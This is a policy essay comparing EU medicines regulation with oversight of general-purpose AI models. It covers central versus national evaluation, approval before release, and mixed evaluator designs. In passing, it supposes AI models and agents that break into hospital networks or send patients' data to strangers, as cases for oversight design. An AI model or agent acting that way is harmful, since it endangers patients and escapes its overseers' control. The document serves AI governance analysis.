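A&O Shearman's *Innovators can protect data exclusivity in Concerned Member States* explains the Court of Justice's 2018 ruling. The Finnish agency couldn't recalculate the dates once it had accepted the report. A Finnish court could, but it couldn't examine whether Germany's original authorisation was lawful. An agency may therefore have to issue an authorisation that it believes is wrong and that national courts may then overturn. Courts in different countries could also reach opposite results. The Court's adviser accepted this because the alternative was "black holes in judicial protection".

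The ruling didn't end such disputes. In *Orion Corporation v The Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* (2019), a Finnish company asked the English High Court of Justice to examine a 2002 Czech authorisation for its sedative. Because of that authorisation, regulators counted the protection period for the company's data from May 2004, when the Czech Republic joined the EU. The sedative received EU-wide authorisation only in 2011, after trials costing more than €50 million. Orion accepted that its claim appeared to conflict with the Astellas ruling, but argued that its case was different.

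The AI Act could produce similar problems. If France restricts a Lyon firm's recruitment tool and no other country objects, Poland must restrict it too. The firm can challenge the Polish order in Poland, but it is unclear whether a Polish court could review the French tests behind it. If the French authority also relied on information from the AI Office about the underlying model, that information would be a third set of evidence. National courts can't declare EU acts invalid and must ask the Court of Justice, which may not treat an informal note from the AI Office as a reviewable act.

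*From Integration to Exclusion* suggests letting national courts refer questions to one another, but considers this politically implausible. Purely central decisions are simpler. For centrally authorised medicines, the only gap the study found was that competitors and associations have difficulty getting into court.

### If the centre doesn't act

Suppose Spain believes that a new model can help criminals shut down hospitals, and the Commission decides not to intervene. Spain has no power under the AI Act to restrict the model itself, but it has several partial alternatives:

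- Sue the Commission. A government can formally call on it to act and go to court if it hasn't taken a position within two months. A reasoned refusal counts as a position, so Spain would then have to challenge the refusal instead.
- Restrict products. Spanish authorities can act against systems that other companies have built on the model. They would have to do this product by product, and couldn't touch the developer's own chatbot.
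- Use other laws, such as data protection or criminal law. These apply only if the model's conduct happens to break them.
- Invoke national security, which the treaties leave to member states. Spain could very likely keep the model out of its ministries. A ban on all sales would be riskier, because the Court of Justice has held that a government can't escape EU law merely by citing national security.

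The lawsuit would be hard to win, since the Act mostly says that the Commission "may" use its powers. For AI systems, an early Council draft would have required the AI Office to open proceedings whenever it had a reasonable suspicion. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reports that the next draft made this optional. Under the final law, the Office can refuse a national request if it gives reasons. A duty to act would have given governments a much stronger case in court, though it could have forced a small team to spend its time on minor suspicions.

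The treaties also let a country ask the Commission to approve stricter national rules. But new rules must be based on new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, and they must address a problem specific to that country. Rules addressing a model that threatens hospitals everywhere would be very unlikely to qualify.

Other EU laws provide a fallback. ESMA could restrict short selling only after national authorities had failed to deal with the threat, so two levels could act. In medicines, a country can urgently suspend the use of a centrally authorised product on its territory, as long as it tells the Commission and the EMA by the next working day. The AI Act has no equivalent for models. A government that was sure of the danger might order a suspension anyway and defend it in court later, and the provider might comply to avoid a public dispute, but neither would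 make the order lawful.

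## What the medicines record can teach AI oversight, and the mixed designs proposed

Medicines and AI models can both harm people in every member state, and authorities need specialists to assess both. Most of the differences relevant to oversight strengthen the case for making decisions centrally, but some weaken the case for relying on a single team of evaluators.

### Where medicines and models differ

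A company can't sell a medicine in the EU until an authority approves it. The provider of a general-purpose AI model must test the model and reduce its risks, but it can release the model without anyone's permission. A new medicine therefore stays off the market if the EMA does nothing, while a new model stays available if the AI Office does nothing. When national agencies argue for months over a medicine, patients in the countries that haven't approved it may miss a useful treatment, but they aren't exposed to a dangerous one. A similar argument about a model could go on while millions of people were using it. The risk of such delays favours one authority that can decide quickly for the whole EU. But a central authority that fails to act is also more dangerous for AI than for medicines, which strengthens the case for national emergency powers like those in medicines law.

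Testing methods are much more settled for medicines than for AI. Regulators have measured liver damage from drugs for decades and have statistics on how often to expect it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine whether American-style drug approval would suit the most advanced AI. They consider the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk perhaps the most important obstacle. They also note that testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Banks' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

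Mutual recognition would work badly under these conditions. European medicines agencies took 30 years to accept a duty to recognise one another's assessments, even though they were judging the same kinds of clinical trial. The case for a central decision is therefore stronger while methods are young. But nobody yet knows which method is best, which weakens the case for using a single method centrally. Carpenter and Ezell worry that regulators lose chances to learn if harmonised rules become too uniform.

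A medicine's molecule stays the same after approval, so reports from thousands of patients add up to evidence about one product. But a provider may update an AI model every few weeks, and its customers can retrain it or connect it to new tools. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the AI Act tacitly assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, which is a poor assumption for AI agents. If a provider released a new version every two months and each needed a 210-day assessment like the EMA's, three more versions would appear before the first assessment was finished.

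Medical-device regulation has a partial solution. Rost notes that the FDA accepts advance plans for devices that will change after approval, so the maker doesn't need a new application for every planned change. A supervisor of AI models could agree in advance which changes require new tests. However, none of the more than 1,250 AI devices the FDA had authorised by early 2025 used generative AI, so this approach is untested on anything like a chatbot. Frequent updates favour central oversight because 27 national authorities would struggle to keep up with every version. A central team that knew the previous version could concentrate on what had changed.

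The small number of AI companies also favours central oversight. National agencies share the work of assessing medicines partly because there is so much of it. The most capable AI models come from a handful of providers, so a well-staffed central team could handle all of them. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may even depend on having few enough companies for a regulator to watch, though cheaper training could increase the number of AI developers. A small market also gives each provider more bargaining power. The EU can refuse one of a hundred medicines with little political difficulty, but refusing one of the three or four best AI models would upset many businesses. A single member state would find that even harder than the EU would.

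The last difference is expertise. The EMA could borrow assessors because national agencies had employed them for decades, whereas few member states have an AI institute with anyone to lend. The shortage favours pooling experts, but also means the EU can't simply copy the EMA. It would have to build national teams alongside the central one, or accept a central team whose work few outsiders could check.

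Medicines regulation also developed slowly. Carpenter and Ezell trace American drug approval to a 1906 law that let the government remove drugs only after they had gone on sale. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962. European countries long had weaker standards than the United States but raised them towards the American level, the opposite of a race to the bottom.

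### Should models need approval before release?

Whether a model needs approval is a separate question from which level of government decides. The EU already uses all four combinations:

| | National authorities decide | The Commission decides |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | Most generic medicines | New cancer medicines |
| No approval before sale | Most AI systems | General-purpose AI models |

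Someone can therefore support central supervision of models and still oppose prior approval.

The case for approval starts with the difficulty of correcting mistakes later. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and spread quickly, and that it is hard to keep a model safe once people are using it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2023) draws on interviews with 20 experts and compares AI models with the FDA's riskiest class of medical devices. It recommends an approval gate at which the provider has to prove that its model is safe. Outside auditors would check the evidence, and the regulator could examine it directly.

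Later support came from *Certified Safe* (2024), which recommends that regulators take several preparatory steps before requiring approval for the most advanced models. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, also called for FDA-style approval, as Shibu (2026) reports in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. Hinton said that convincing the FDA takes about a billion dollars' worth of work and that AI should face at least that kind of requirement, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026).

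Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful, though they don't reject approval outright. They describe approval as compulsory testing combined with a veto. The veto gives companies a reason to test more thoroughly, and companies that plan further products also have a reason to keep the regulator's trust. Both incentives could work on AI developers. But a regulator whose tests can't distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one will either approve nearly everything or block models for weak reasons.

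The AI Now Institute (2024) concluded that the FDA's methods transfer best to finished applications and may face intractable problems if regulators apply them to the underlying models. Stein and Dunlop put their main checkpoint at the model because risks start spreading to other products from there. They disagree partly about which risks matter most. A regulator can test a diagnostic tool against a clear medical purpose, but a model that can break into hospital networks is dangerous in any product.

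American opponents of approval have other concerns. The Center for Data Innovation prefers voluntary testing in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026), and contrasts the American government as a "collaborator" with the EU as an "adversary". The contrast is exaggerated, since the AI Office has so far relied heavily on dialogue. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) expects an AI version of the FDA to punish companies the government dislikes. This objection is harder to dismiss, because a government that can delay a valuable product can ask for favours in return for approving it. It applies most strongly to a central veto, since the company has no other authority to turn to. Clear criteria, deadlines and court review would reduce the danger but not remove it.

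Requiring approval only at the point of sale would also not have covered the models involved in the break-in at Hugging Face if they were still in development. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether companies should need permission for large training runs as well. In *Why we should regulate AI before deployment*, the Centre for Future Generations argues that governments should intervene before companies develop dangerous systems, partly because a model that keeps learning after release could make its original tests irrelevant.

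The strongest practical objection to introducing approval in the EU is the shortage of staff. Stein and Dunlop point out that Britain's civil aviation regulator has more than 1,000 employees and its nuclear regulator about 700, and they think an EU agency for AI should have much more money than either. If the EU introduced approval now, with about 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit, it would probably lead to long delays or superficial checks.

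The medicines record gives reason to doubt a compromise in which regulators approve an AI model early and require more tests later. Companies made 85 commitments to carry out further studies of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later they had fulfilled only 26, according to research that Carpenter and Ezell cite.

### National institutes lead and the Commission decides

An EMA-style design would let national institutes do most of the testing and leave the decision to the Commission. The support for this design comes more from the EMA's record than from AI policy proposals. Stein and Dunlop, for example, modelled their proposal on the FDA and left international questions aside.

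A rapporteur-style design would give AI institutes a role that fits their current powers. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, looked at the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models. They found that almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on their findings. The bodies wouldn't need that power under this design, because the Commission would act for them.

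Suppose a developer plans to release a model that is much better at hacking than its predecessor. France's AI institute, INESIA, leads the evaluation, and an invented Dutch institute co-leads it. The timetable and results are also invented.

| Week | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The developer gives the AI Office its planned release date. The AI Board chooses the two institutes and excludes anyone who has advised the developer. |
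| 2 | The AI Office arranges access for both teams on its own secure computers, including to a version of the model with weaker safeguards. |
| 3–5 | The teams test the model separately, without seeing each other's results. |
| 6 | The teams compare results. The model broke into a practice hospital network in three of the French team's 20 attempts and in none of the Dutch team's. The Dutch team had used a lower computing limit. With the French limit, it gets the same result. |
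| 7 | Other member states comment on the joint report, and the developer responds. |
| 8 | The Commission asks the developer to strengthen the model's safeguards before release and publishes a summary of the report. |

The French team would also lead the assessment of later versions, testing mainly what had changed. The developer has no say here in who assesses its model. If it did, it might have picked the Dutch institute because of its lower computing limit.

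Under the present law, however, the developer could release the model in week three, and the teams would then be testing a product already in use. The AI Office could perhaps try part of this design now by appointing the institutes as its independent experts. Routine evaluation before release would probably require an amendment to the Act.

The main weakness is that few institutes could lead. France's INESIA might get a large share of the work, and it would be an awkward choice for a model from the French developer Mistral. Smaller countries could contribute individual specialists, as they do in the EMA's multinational teams, but it would be years before many of them could lead.

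### Joint teams and second evaluators

The Commission could instead put evaluators from several countries into one team, as the European Central Bank does with bank supervisors. An AI Office official would lead the team, national institutes would lend it specialists for a few months at a time, and it would write one report for the Commission. The AI Office's joint tests with the British and Australian institutes suggest that such cooperation is feasible, and it is probably the quickest way to enlarge the Office's small unit. But the whole team would follow one test plan, so everyone may overlook the same danger. Small institutes could also lose their best people to Brussels for long periods.

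A second evaluator with a separate method would address the first problem. It would get the same access as the central team, choose its own tests, and report before seeing the central team's results. If either raised an alarm, both would re-examine the model. Landau's defence of duplication in government supports this design. Rost also lists redundancy and resistance to single points of failure among the requirements for good AI oversight.

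The difficulty is keeping the second evaluator's methods independent. The rules could require it to collect a different kind of evidence. For example, if the central team studied how a model behaves, the second evaluator could study the model's internal workings. Carpenter and Ezell describe these approaches as complementary, though in 2024 researchers often studied internal workings in small models. The second evaluator would also need its own budget and the right to publish without the Commission's permission. Otherwise, the Commission could ignore an inconvenient warning without anyone noticing.

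### Central evaluation with national checks on use

The AI Act is already close to a fourth design, in which a central body evaluates models and national authorities check how organisations use them. Stein and Dunlop want to add a second approval gate for risky uses, run by each sector's regulators. After testing a model in the national language, a health regulator might allow hospitals to use it to summarise patients' records but not to recommend doses. This would draw on local knowledge that evaluators in Brussels may lack.

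The design depends on a clear boundary between a model and its use, and agents blur that boundary. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that dividing enforcement between the AI Office and national authorities could delay action against agents. Suppose a Spanish firm's agent, built on an American model, starts sending patients' data to strangers. The Spanish authority may need information about the model to find the cause, and the AI Office may need the firm's records. The present 30-day limit for some of these requests is a long time if the agent is still running. A shared case file and a much shorter deadline for urgent cases would help.

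### Licensed private evaluators

Governments could also license private companies or non-profits to evaluate models. An authority would set minimum standards, providers would hire a licensed evaluator, and the authority would check some of the evaluators' reports and withdraw licences for poor work. The EU already uses notified bodies in a similar way for some high-risk AI systems.

US Congress members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed "independent verification organizations" in a draft bill in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Their revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent assessments of the largest developers, according to Obernolte's office. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, praised the bill's auditing provisions in a statement published by Capitol Releases. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is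 About to Design an AI Regulator* discusses a related idea, an industry regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves under government oversight.

Private evaluators can offer higher salaries than governments, but they would compete for business from the providers they assess. As under mutual recognition, companies would choose their assessor, and an evaluator that lost its clients could go bankrupt. Stein and Dunlop report that oversight which doesn't depend on industry money and expertise finds more problems, and more serious ones. One possible remedy, based on how the EMA appoints rapporteurs, is for the AI Office to choose the evaluator and the provider to pay for the evaluation.

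### The American contrast

The United States has almost the reverse of the EU's arrangement, because states have binding laws on the most advanced models while the federal government tests them mainly by agreement. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A White House order in June 2026 set up a voluntary evaluation process and specified that it is not a licensing scheme. The government lacks clear legal authority to make such vetting compulsory, for reasons that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, discussed with Lawfare. Congress could override (pre-empt) the state laws but hadn't done so by early December. The first Obernolte–Trahan draft would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan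 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would pre-empt less. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, though the new Congress could pass a federal standard. Unlike the EU's rules for models, the first Obernolte–Trahan draft would have let state attorneys general enforce the federal standard alongside the federal government, so that the latter "isn't a single point of failure" (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). A similar rule in the EU would let Spain enforce the AI Act against a model provider even if the Commission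 had decided not to.
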